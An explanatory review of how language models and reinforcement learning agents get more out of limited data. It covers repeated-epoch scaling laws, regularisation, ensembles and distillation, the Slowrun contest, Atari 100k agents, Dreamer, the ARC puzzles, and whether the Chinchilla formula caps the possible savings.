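The simplest way to use more computation on a fixed text is to train on it again. *Scaling data-constrained language models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps. Training for up to four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text, according to the summary in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026). After that, the gains from further repetition shrank quickly.

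Muennighoff and colleagues turned this into a formula, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) restate in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. It replaces D, the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula, with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R\* were 15, for example, four epochs would be worth about 3.7 epochs of new text, sixteen would be worth about 10.5, and repeating the text forever would be worth 16.

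According to this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises. Kim and colleagues note that the 2023 team knew of the discrepancy and left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

Lovelace and colleagues put those runs back in. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The harm from repetition grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was worse for larger models and smaller collections of text. The simplest version of their scaling law counts every repeated token as new and then adds a penalty for overfitting:

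L = E + A/N^α + B/[U × (1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty, and so does halving the amount of text.

For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the 2023 law predicts that the best model has 950 million parameters and trains for seven epochs, while the most detailed version of the new law predicts 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one's loss was about 0.09 lower.

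Neither law describes a limit on what can be learned from the text, because the constants depend on the training recipe. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

### Regularisation at 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues, at Stanford University, asked how low the loss could go on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computation. They started with a standard recipe and tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each model size. A model with 300 million parameters did best with eight epochs, and its loss rose if training continued for much longer. Larger models helped very little. Increasing the parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The standard recipe's lowest loss was 3.75.

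They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. With this change, every increase in size lowered the loss, and the results closely followed a curve:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the second term approaches zero, so the curve predicts a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model trained this way. This is a small extrapolation from the measurements, because the curve is within 0.04 of its limit at 1.4 billion parameters.

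The data-efficiency multiplier at that limit is 2.29, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters achieved 2.09 without extrapolation. So tuning a setting that every developer already has helped about as much as doubling the text, though the team had to retune the learning rate and the number of epochs along with it.

Another neglected setting, batch size, can have some of the same effects. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) studied this setting, which is the number of text sequences the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Large batches are convenient because many chips can work on them at once. With small batches, each adjustment uses less text and is therefore noisier, which probably makes memorisation harder.

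Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens. Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977, but smaller batches than that raised the loss. Further changes brought it down to 2.946, and the most useful were cutting the documents into new sequences for every epoch and applying weight decay to the table that represents the vocabulary.

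These changes also raised the number of epochs that were worth running:

| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Recipe | Epochs at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million | Standard | 8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million | Strong weight decay | 16 |
| Min | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | Large batches | 8 |
| Min | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | Small batches | 20 |
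| Min | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | Small batches and the further changes | 32 |
| Min | 153 million | 1 billion | Tuned batches and the further changes | 240 |

The four-epoch rule was therefore partly a result of using training recipes designed for a single pass. The table also gives a reason not to multiply the gains from different papers, since they may overlap. At a batch size of 64, the best weight decay in Min's experiments was only 0.3, regardless of training length. Small batches apparently removed much of the need for strong weight decay, at least with this much text per parameter.

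### Several models instead of one

After tuning a single model, Kim and colleagues trained ensembles. They started each member from different random parameters and trained it on the text in a different order, then averaged the members' raw scores for the next token. An ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, reached a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

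| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | How the team obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | Best measured result |
| Strong regularisation, one infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated twice |

The multiplier of 5.17 comes from the last row, which describes a setup that nobody can train. The best ensemble the team built had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each and a multiplier of 3.75. The standard recipe's loss is also 3.75, but this is a coincidence. Training those five models took roughly 50 times as much computation, by the 6ND rule, as training the standard recipe's model with 600 million parameters.

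Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain how averaging helps, using a simplified mathematical model of training. For an ensemble of K models, the expected squared error is

shared error + (one model's error − shared error)/K

The shared error is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. It is large when the models tend to be wrong in the same direction and close to zero when their mistakes are unrelated. If one model's error is 1.0 and the shared error is 0.6, averaging the predictions of four models gives an error of 0.7, and averaging more models can't reduce it below 0.6.

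Training for too long mostly increases the part of the error that differs between models, at least in the case the team solved. This is consistent with the Stanford experiments, where each member of the best ensembles overfitted slightly. A little memorisation harms a single model, but in an ensemble the members' mistakes partly cancel.

In experiments on real text, Yang, Miao and Bordelon found that averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for the same computation. Their theory also implies a limit to averaging, because all the models learn from the same text and share whatever errors come from gaps in it. In their simplified model, the error left in an infinitely large ensemble shrinks only when the amount of data grows. This limit applies to averaging models of one kind, so models with a better inductive bias could have a smaller shared error on the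 same text.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute through distillation. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text without a prompt, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single new model on the mixture. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained without the ensemble's help. It therefore kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters.

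The same procedure worked when the teacher was a single model of the same size as the student. The student did much better than its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 limit. Since no new information about the world had entered the process, the original text must have contained learnable patterns that the first round of training missed.

All these figures are losses, and a lower loss is useful only if the model also becomes more capable. The Stanford team chose its recipes by loss alone, then tested them on three sets of school-level science and everyday reasoning questions. The best ensemble beat the best model without strong regularisation by 9 per cent on average. The test was fair because the team chose the recipes first, but the questions were easy. The result is only weak evidence about whether a data-efficient recipe would help with difficult mathematics or long programming tasks,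 which models this small can't do.

### The Slowrun contest

In February 2026 the research group Q Labs launched *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a public contest to train language models on limited data. All entrants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the model with the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The name plays on contests that reward fast training. In the unlimited category, entrants may use up to 64 high-end chips for a week.

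The organisers reported that their first entry was 2.4 times as data-efficient as modded-nanogpt, a small public recipe. A commenter in Hacker News' *NanoGPT Slowrun* thread questioned the comparison because people had tuned modded-nanogpt for speed. The organisers replied that modded-nanogpt was also much more data-efficient than the plain recipe it came from. By 19 March, Q Labs was reporting 10 times the data efficiency of a standard baseline.

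Part of that rise came from the change of baseline. Reading each record off the nanochat curve, which Mandal and colleagues later published, puts them all on one scale:

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Multiplier against nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before | 3.126 | 8.0 |
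| 19 March | Ten models, with some layers applied repeatedly | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | A larger ensemble and further changes to the recipe | 3.001 | 12.1 |

On this scale, the multiplier grew about 2.6-fold in three weeks, not fourfold. That is still much faster than progress on optimisers, where a decade of work cut the text needed by perhaps a quarter. The speed suggests the problem had been neglected, since a few volunteers rarely make this much progress on a well-studied problem in a few weeks.

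The early jumps also required the fewest new ideas. Strong weight decay and ensembling came from the Stanford work, and both are decades-old techniques that most language model developers had stopped using.

Much of the later gain required far more computation. The first entry took about 47 minutes on eight chips and cost about $12. The April record took 68 hours on 32 chips, or nearly 350 times as many chip-hours. However, a separate category limits each entry to one hour on eight chips. The record in that category fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, which raises the multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1 with only about a quarter more training time. Entrants achieved this with many small changes, including reshuffling the text for every epoch, averaging a model's parameters over the last part of training and having it predict tokens further ahead.

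A contest like this can overstate progress, because entrants keep the changes that happen to do well on one sample of held-out text. That sample has 10 million tokens, so luck probably explains little of a drop as large as 0.4. Luck matters more for the latest records, which differ by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

### How q0 trains and combines its models

The strongest published result on this problem is q0, which Mandal and colleagues released in June 2026. It builds an ensemble with less computation. An ordinary ensemble wastes computation because every member starts from scratch, relearns basic grammar and ends up about as good as the others.

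With q0, one training run produces many members. The run consists of cycles of two epochs each. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, so the parameters move a long way. The rate then falls to 8 per cent of its peak, the parameters settle, and the program saves a copy of the model, called a snapshot. Raising the rate again pushes the model towards a different solution. The main experiment used two runs of 64 cycles each, giving 128 snapshots.

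After the first eight cycles, each model is trained not only to predict the next token, as in ordinary training, but also to match the probabilities that the previous snapshot gave to every possible token. If the text reads "she poured a cup of tea", the previous snapshot might have given "coffee" a high probability and "gravel" almost none. Matching those probabilities teaches the model that tea and coffee occur in similar places, which the word "tea" alone does not. Without this step, the ensemble's loss was 3.028 instead of 3.003. On the nanochat curve, those losses correspond to 10.8 and 12.0 times the data, respectively.

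The last step is to choose how much each snapshot counts. The team set aside about 132,000 tokens that no model had trained on and adjusted the weights to minimise the loss of the combined prediction. The procedure often favoured snapshots that were mediocre alone but right where others were wrong. When the team allowed only eight members, just two of them were among the eight snapshots with the lowest individual loss. (Mandal and colleagues compare this weighting to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages over all computable explanations of the data.)

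With these methods, q0 needed 56 epochs to match an ordinary ensemble that had used 256. With 960 epochs and 480 snapshots, it reached a loss of 2.987 and the multiplier of 12.9 against nanochat. That run processed 96 billion tokens of repeated text, about 75 times as many as nanochat would have needed to reach the same loss with new text.

Returns were falling by then, and going from 256 to 960 epochs lowered the loss by just 0.016. Most results come from a single training run per configuration, although repeated runs during development stayed within about 0.001 of each other.

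The multiplier of 16 on question answering is less precise than it looks. The scaled-up version of q0 answered 66.0 per cent of the questions correctly on average, against 64.4 per cent for the ordinary ensemble. The standard error was 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points on each of the three tests, or roughly 0.7 points for the average. Lowering or raising q0's average by that much changes the multiplier to about 13 or 18. The results therefore support the claim that the lower loss brought better answers, but not that q0 saves more data when measured by question answering than by loss.

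### Hiding words and the dispute over diffusion

Another way to get more from a fixed text is to change the exercise on each pass, as diffusion language models do by design. An ordinary (autoregressive) model predicts the next token, while a diffusion model usually fills in tokens hidden at random in a passage, using the words on both sides. Because the hidden tokens change each time, the same passage provides a new exercise in every epoch.

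*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models do much better than ordinary autoregressive models when data is scarce. The autoregressive models did better at first but soon began to overfit as the researchers repeated the text. The diffusion models kept improving and ended with a lower loss. If the diffusion objective itself were the cause, developers short of text would have to abandon the autoregressive design behind nearly all current language models.

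Later work points to a simpler cause. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with both the usual weight decay and a much stronger one. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

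Strong weight decay removed the diffusion model's advantage, but the ordinary model may not be better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* similarly finds that ordinary models can match or beat diffusion models if they use weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It attributes most of the diffusion models' benefit to randomly hiding tokens.

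The original experiments had therefore compared diffusion with a poorly regularised ordinary model. The table also shows that separate gains may not add up. Diffusion lowered the loss by 0.28 with the usual weight decay, and strong weight decay lowered the ordinary model's loss by 0.46, but using both gave no better result than strong weight decay alone.

Hiding tokens still helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues gave an ordinary model each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and trained it to predict the next token both times. When added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317. The loss fell at every model size and with every random starting point they tested, and the method also helped on computer code. The team estimates that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

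They needed a new scaling law to make that estimate. In the Chinchilla formula, the model-size and data terms are separate, so cutting the data from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise the loss of a small model and a large model by the same amount. In their experiments, the large model's loss rose more. Their formula, SoftQ, links the two terms and predicted the results better than the Chinchilla formula or one like Muennighoff's.

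### Making new text from old

If repeating documents eventually stops helping, a model might write new ones. Having a stronger model write them would hide the real data cost, because that model learned from far more text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided this by using only the original collection. *Continually self-improving AI* describes the procedure:

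1. Find pairs of related documents in the collection.
2. Train a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Run that model over the whole collection and train on the results together with the original text.

The idea is that standard training mostly teaches a model how words relate within one document. Two articles about the same bridge collapse, for instance, contain information about each other, but a model trained on them weeks apart may never connect them. The synthetic documents make those connections explicit. In writing them, the model tended to pick out a central idea and write something new about it rather than just paraphrase.

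The team tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, using up to 1 trillion training tokens in total. With equal computation, it consistently beat repeating the original text. It also provided a significant fraction of the gain from having 20 times as much real text, though it still fell well short of the full gain. These results are important because the experiments were much larger than the others.

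*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) went further and used data with no language in it. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to their neighbours' values. The team generated patterns using small random neural networks as the rules and kept only the most complex, judged by how far a file-compression program could shrink them. A language model trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns before ordinary text improved by up to 6 per cent at language modelling and learned up to 1.6 times as fast. To predict the patterns, a model must work out a hidden rule from examples, which might be useful practice for language.

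Stern and colleagues reproduced most of the gain, with an improvement of 5.4 per cent. Then they made the initial random numbers in the model's vocabulary table much smaller. This helped both versions, but it helped the model without the patterns more, which closed the gap. The reported gain had depended on unfavourable starting values for the baseline.

When the starting point was tuned for every method, the patterns still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, provided the extra computation was not counted. The benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. With a fixed computing budget, training repeatedly on 100 million tokens of real text always gave a lower loss than using part of the budget on artificial data. The models also forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they trained on language. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented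 the forgetting but did not significantly improve the language modelling.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments used between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion. A method that helps a model learn the basics of English from very little text may do less for one trained on most of the web, as happened with the cellular automata at a much smaller scale.

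Some evidence suggests that the larger gains persist as the amount of text grows. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a multiplier of more than 5 at all four dataset sizes. Their fitted curves imply that it would stay about the same with more text. But 33 trillion tokens is about 20,000 times their largest dataset, and they extrapolated every multiplier to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

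The recipe would have to change at that scale. The largest models in the 200-million-token experiments had seven parameters for every token of text. Keeping that ratio for 33 trillion tokens would require a model with about 230 trillion parameters, and an ensemble would need several of them. Developers would have to use far smaller models relative to their data. Such models overfit less, so strong regularisation would have less to correct.

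Training time is also an obstacle, even with unlimited chips. The work in a small batch can be split across only so many chips, and each step has to wait for the previous one. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters could need more than 20 years to get near its best loss on 10 trillion unique tokens. Larger batches would shorten training but lose some of the benefit of small ones. The best batch size depends on the deadline, and in Min's experiments a small batch on fewer chips sometimes beat a large batch on more chips in the same time.

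These drawbacks matter much less where text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues point out that collections in specialised fields and less common languages are often orders of magnitude smaller than the available computation could use. A billion tokens in a rarely written language is within the range researchers have already tested. However, a developer would normally start from a pretrained model in that case, and nearly all the multipliers above come from models trained from scratch.

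## Learning from few trials in games, control and puzzles

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent has to produce its own data by acting, whereas language models learn from text that already exists. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, chooses an action and may receive a reward, such as points. From this it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Sample efficiency here means how few steps the agent needs in the real environment. Steps take little time in a fast simulator, but on a robot each one is slower and can break something, so researchers in this field had reasons to save data well before text became scarce.

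### The Atari 100k test

Most of this work uses a test from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019). An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Each step lasts four frames, so 100,000 steps take a little under two hours at 60 frames a second. DQN, the DeepMind agent that made this kind of learning well known, played each game for 200 million frames, or about 925 hours.

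The games award points on very different scales, so researchers convert every score:

normalised score = (agent − random)/(human − random)

Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent with 59.3 points gets a normalised score of 2. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) traces the reference scores to the team that built DQN. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that a professional games tester set them after about two hours of practice.

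The choice of games makes the test easier than it sounds. Kaiser and colleagues kept only games in which their own agent or an existing one did better than random play within 100,000 steps. Schwarzer and colleagues tried 29 other Atari games and found them significantly harder.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

Kaiser and colleagues built their agent, SimPLe, around a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. After a first recording of random play, they repeated a loop 15 times:

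1. Train the world model to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the chosen action.
2. Train the policy on games that the world model generates.
3. Play the real game for 6,400 steps with the new policy and add the recording to the data.

SimPLe took 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million imagined ones, nearly 150 for every real step. Each imagined game began from a real recorded moment, and most lasted only 50 steps because small prediction errors build up. SimPLe's average normalised score of 0.443 was far below the human reference, but SimPLe beat Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, on almost every game.

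SimPLe's advantage over Rainbow soon disappeared. Agents like Rainbow store past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for a million steps. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) adapted Rainbow to 100,000 steps by training after every step instead of every fourth, starting training sooner, and counting rewards over 20 steps instead of 3. The new version trained on 3.2 million replayed steps and had no world model. It beat SimPLe on 13 of the 26 games and lost on the other 13. As with diffusion language models, much of the reported gain had come from comparison with a baseline tuned for a different amount of data.

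### From EfficientZero to EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), was the first agent to pass the human reference on both the mean and the median. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind agent that uses its world model to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. MuZero did poorly with so little data, with a mean of 0.562. Ye and colleagues made three changes to it, then removed them one at a time to see what each contributed.

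EfficientZero's most important change to MuZero was to give the world model more to learn from. MuZero's model learned only from rewards, estimates of future reward and the moves chosen by its search, which are only a few numbers per step. EfficientZero's model also had to predict an internal summary of the next screen, which contains hundreds of numbers. Without this prediction task, EfficientZero's mean score fell from 1.943 to 0.881.

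The second change was to predict the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball but hard to tell on which frame the point will be lost. The third change was to rely less on the rewards in older recordings, which reflect the agent's earlier, worse play. EfficientZero used a fresh search to estimate the rest. Removing either change lowered the mean score to about 1.5.

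Schwarzer and colleagues then reached similar scores with BBF, an agent that does not plan ahead. They made its network much larger and trained it eight times per real step, 32 times as often as DQN. Larger networks had made an earlier agent worse, so BBF needed weight decay and regular resets to limit overfitting. Each reset set the last layers to random values and moved the earlier layers halfway toward random values. BBF was also trained to predict its own future internal states, much as EfficientZero is. Training took about 10 hours on half of one high-end chip, while EfficientZero took 8.5 hours on four chips and about 512 processor cores.

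*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the best published averages. It uses a more efficient search and recalculates how promising old situations were using the current world model, instead of relying on rewards earned by an outdated policy.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, with 500 times the data | 2015 | 2.20 | 0.96 | |
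| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 |
| SPR, which introduced BBF's prediction objective | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 7 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 |

In five years, researchers trying to use less data cut the play needed to reach DQN's level by a factor of about 500. That is far more than the multipliers of 4 to 13 for language models, but DQN was an early agent whose designers weren't trying to save data.

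EfficientZero V2 also learns to control simulated robots. Wang and colleagues tested it on 20 tasks in which the agent sees only camera images and has 100,000 or 200,000 steps to learn. Its mean score was 726, compared with 498 for DreamerV3, a widely used agent with a world model. When the agents received exact positions and speeds instead of images, it scored 723, slightly below the best competitor's 741. Its lead over other agents shrank as they all got more data.

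Progress on Atari 100k has been slow since then. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still described EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art, and its own agent had a mean of 1.34. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained one model on all 26 games and reached 1.10, compared with 1.14 when it trained on each game separately, so sharing experience between games did not raise the average. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports 0.93 for an agent without planning. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) has the strongest of these newer agents, with a mean of 1.80 and a median of 1.05.

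This could mean that the methods are approaching a limit, but it could also reflect a shortage of money for computation and the fact that several of the newer projects were trying to avoid computationally heavy search. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) could afford only a quarter of BBF's usual training per step. In that setting, widening the network fivefold lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.72 and took 14 times as long. An ensemble of five ordinary BBF networks raised the score to 0.96 and took 8 times as long. Kim and colleagues had found much the same with text.

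### What the averages hide

EfficientZero V2 scores below the human reference on 11 of the 26 games, even though its mean of 2.43 suggests that it plays about twice as well as a person. In Private Eye it gets about 100 points, against 69,571 for the human reference. In Seaquest it gets 1,974 against 42,055, and in Freeway it scores zero.

A few very high scores make up for these failures. Five games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) account for two thirds of the total, and the mean of the other 21 is only about 1.1. (The individual scores Wang and colleagues list give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, which don't quite match the published averages.) In Breakout the agent scores nearly 14 times the human reference, partly because the reference is only 30.5 points.

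Feigenbaum and colleagues, like many others, therefore report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This stops Breakout from dominating the average, but it hides complete failures. Another solution is to count any score above the human reference as 1. By that measure BBF averages 0.69 and EfficientZero V2 0.66, which reverses their order. Schwarzer and colleagues note that no agent had reached the human score on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

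### Rewards that are hard to find

A LessWrong post lists nine games where the human score is higher than that of every agent Wang and colleagues compared: Alien, Amidar, BattleZone, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest. The post attributes most of the agents' failures to sparse rewards and the need for systematic exploration. Most of the games the agents win easily call for quick reactions and award points often.

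If a reward comes only after ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, random play finds it about once in a million attempts. An agent limited to 100,000 steps gets only 10,000 attempts. Until it finds the reward, its recorded experience contains no sign that the reward exists, so replaying that experience more often or training a better world model on it can't reveal it. People have an advantage here because they start with useful expectations, such as that keys open doors.

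Some of these failures have nothing to do with the size of the budget. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. EfficientZero V2 and DreamerV3 both score 0, but SimPLe scored 20.3 with the same number of steps, and the human reference is 29.6. Those steps were enough to collect the necessary information, but the two agents that are better overall failed to do so. This explanation fits Ms. Pac-Man less well, because the player earns points for every dot. The difficulty there is probably more in planning a route around the ghosts.

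One remedy is to reward curiosity. In *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and Kang, 2025), the agent earns an extra reward for reaching situations its world model is uncertain about. This helped even with a small budget of steps, although it could waste some of them on things that don't affect the score. With far more play, Agent57 used rewards for novelty to beat the human reference on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection. Current methods can therefore learn games with sparse rewards, but doing so in two hours of play remains unsolved.

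### Minecraft from recordings

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes much longer, because the player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, in a world that is different every time. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that experienced players need about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds from scratch without human examples, and it did so within 100 million steps. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours of play.

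Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained a world model to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions. Next they trained the agent to imitate the players and to predict when a recorded action would earn a reward. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model, starting from recorded moments, trying actions and learning from the rewards it predicted.

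Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to do it from recordings alone. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse. Dreamer 4's world model learned most of what it could about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings included them, so future models might learn mainly from ordinary video.

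However, Dreamer 4 used recordings nearly twice as long as DreamerV3's 1,400 hours, so it did not need less play. Its control task was harder, because it worked the mouse and keyboard directly. But it did not face the exploration problem that defeats agents in Private Eye, because the people in the recordings had already done the exploring. The result is strong evidence that imagined practice can improve on recorded behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how quickly an agent could discover diamonds for itself.

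### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill rather than how much skill it already has. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers should not help. Later versions of the test, known as ARC-AGI, use harder tasks.

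A few examples rarely determine a rule by themselves. In one puzzle from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), blue lines extend across the grid and some red boxes turn blue. The examples don't show whether a line has to pass through a box to change it or only touch it, so a solver has to rely on prior assumptions about which rule is more natural. The paper's system used one rule for its first guess and the other for its second.

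The paper treats ARC as a vision problem. The puzzles' rules concern things like boxes, lines and contact, which are obvious in a picture but hard for a language model to recognise when it reads the grid as a string of numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong post concludes that even tests meant to measure sample efficiency on abstract problems depend on human priors. If so, a system may score low because it has the wrong inductive bias for pictures, even if it learns efficiently from suitable input. The paper's system had a visual prior but still differed from people, solving some very hard puzzles and failing some that people find simple.

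The post itself draws a more hopeful conclusion from ARC. It argues that as models acquire richer representations in pretraining, the number of examples they need to learn a new pattern falls towards the human level. High ARC scores would support this, but would not show how much data the pretraining needed.

### Whether imagined experience counts

Byrnes objects to using EfficientZero and Dreamer as evidence that machines are catching up with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, which learned from about 40 million games against itself. If only 100 of those games had to be real and the rest could take place "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how the program learns. He adds that when people replay a memory or imagine a game, they mostly stop paying attention to their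 surroundings, so their replay takes the place of new experience, while a computer's replay adds to it.

SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined steps amount to about 280 hours of play, compared with two hours for the human tester. BBF replays stored steps instead of imagining new ones. It trains on 32 of them at a time, eight times per real step, for a total of 25.6 million replayed steps, or about 470 hours. Neither agent learned from two hours of experience the way a person does, unless the brain also replays events hundreds of times.

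BBF still improves on older agents when replayed steps are counted. DQN replayed about 400 million steps in its 925 hours of play, and BBF reached a similar level with about one sixteenth as many. BBF therefore got more from each replayed step as well as from each real one, although each step took more computation in its larger network. With text, by contrast, the q0 system saved data by processing about 75 times as many tokens as its baseline.

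Byrnes accepts that these methods are useful when computation is plentiful and data is limited, and he applies the same distinction to training a language model for several epochs. His objection weakens the inference that the agents learn as people do, but it does not affect the measured gains in sample efficiency, which counts only data from outside. The inference would be stronger if the brain ran many fast unconscious simulations, as another commenter suggested, but Byrnes replied that he does not find that suggestion plausible.

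## Whether scaling laws set a ceiling on sample efficiency

New training recipes have cut the data that language models and game-playing agents need, but the Chinchilla formula seems to limit the possible savings for language models. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, but the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that, under the formula, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less.

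### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The formula adds a penalty for limited model size, A/N^α, and a penalty for limited data, B/D^β, to the irreducible loss E. Suppose a developer has divided a compute budget between N and D in the best possible way. Computation is proportional to ND, so making the model 1 per cent larger means using about 1 per cent less text. This lowers the size penalty by α per cent and raises the data penalty by β per cent. At the best division the two changes cancel:

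αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data penalty.

Now let N grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow by a factor of (1 + β/α) before the total loss is back where it started. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the developer can divide the amount of text by

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

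This factor is about 8.5 with the original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and about 7 with the corrected ones. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so an infinitely large model would still need roughly 200 billion to match it. The result doesn't depend on A, B, E or the size of the budget, which makes the argument look very general.

The tenfold result depends on starting from a compute-optimal model, and many current models are much smaller relative to their training data. For a model with 49 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens, roughly the proportions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the corrected formula gives a size penalty of 0.092 and a data penalty of 0.024. Removing the size penalty would cut the text needed by a factor of about 77, to some 430 billion tokens. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the gap between present practice and the limit is not always tenfold.

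### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is correct, but it proves something only about the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted that formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, trained with one recipe. Letting N go to infinity extends the fit towards models with very little text for their size, where it works worst. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula did badly only for five such models, one with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of the five had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with similar compute budgets, and the main fit leaves all five out. The robustness that Schaeffer and colleagues found concerns models with around 20 tokens per parameter, so it doesn't support this extrapolation.

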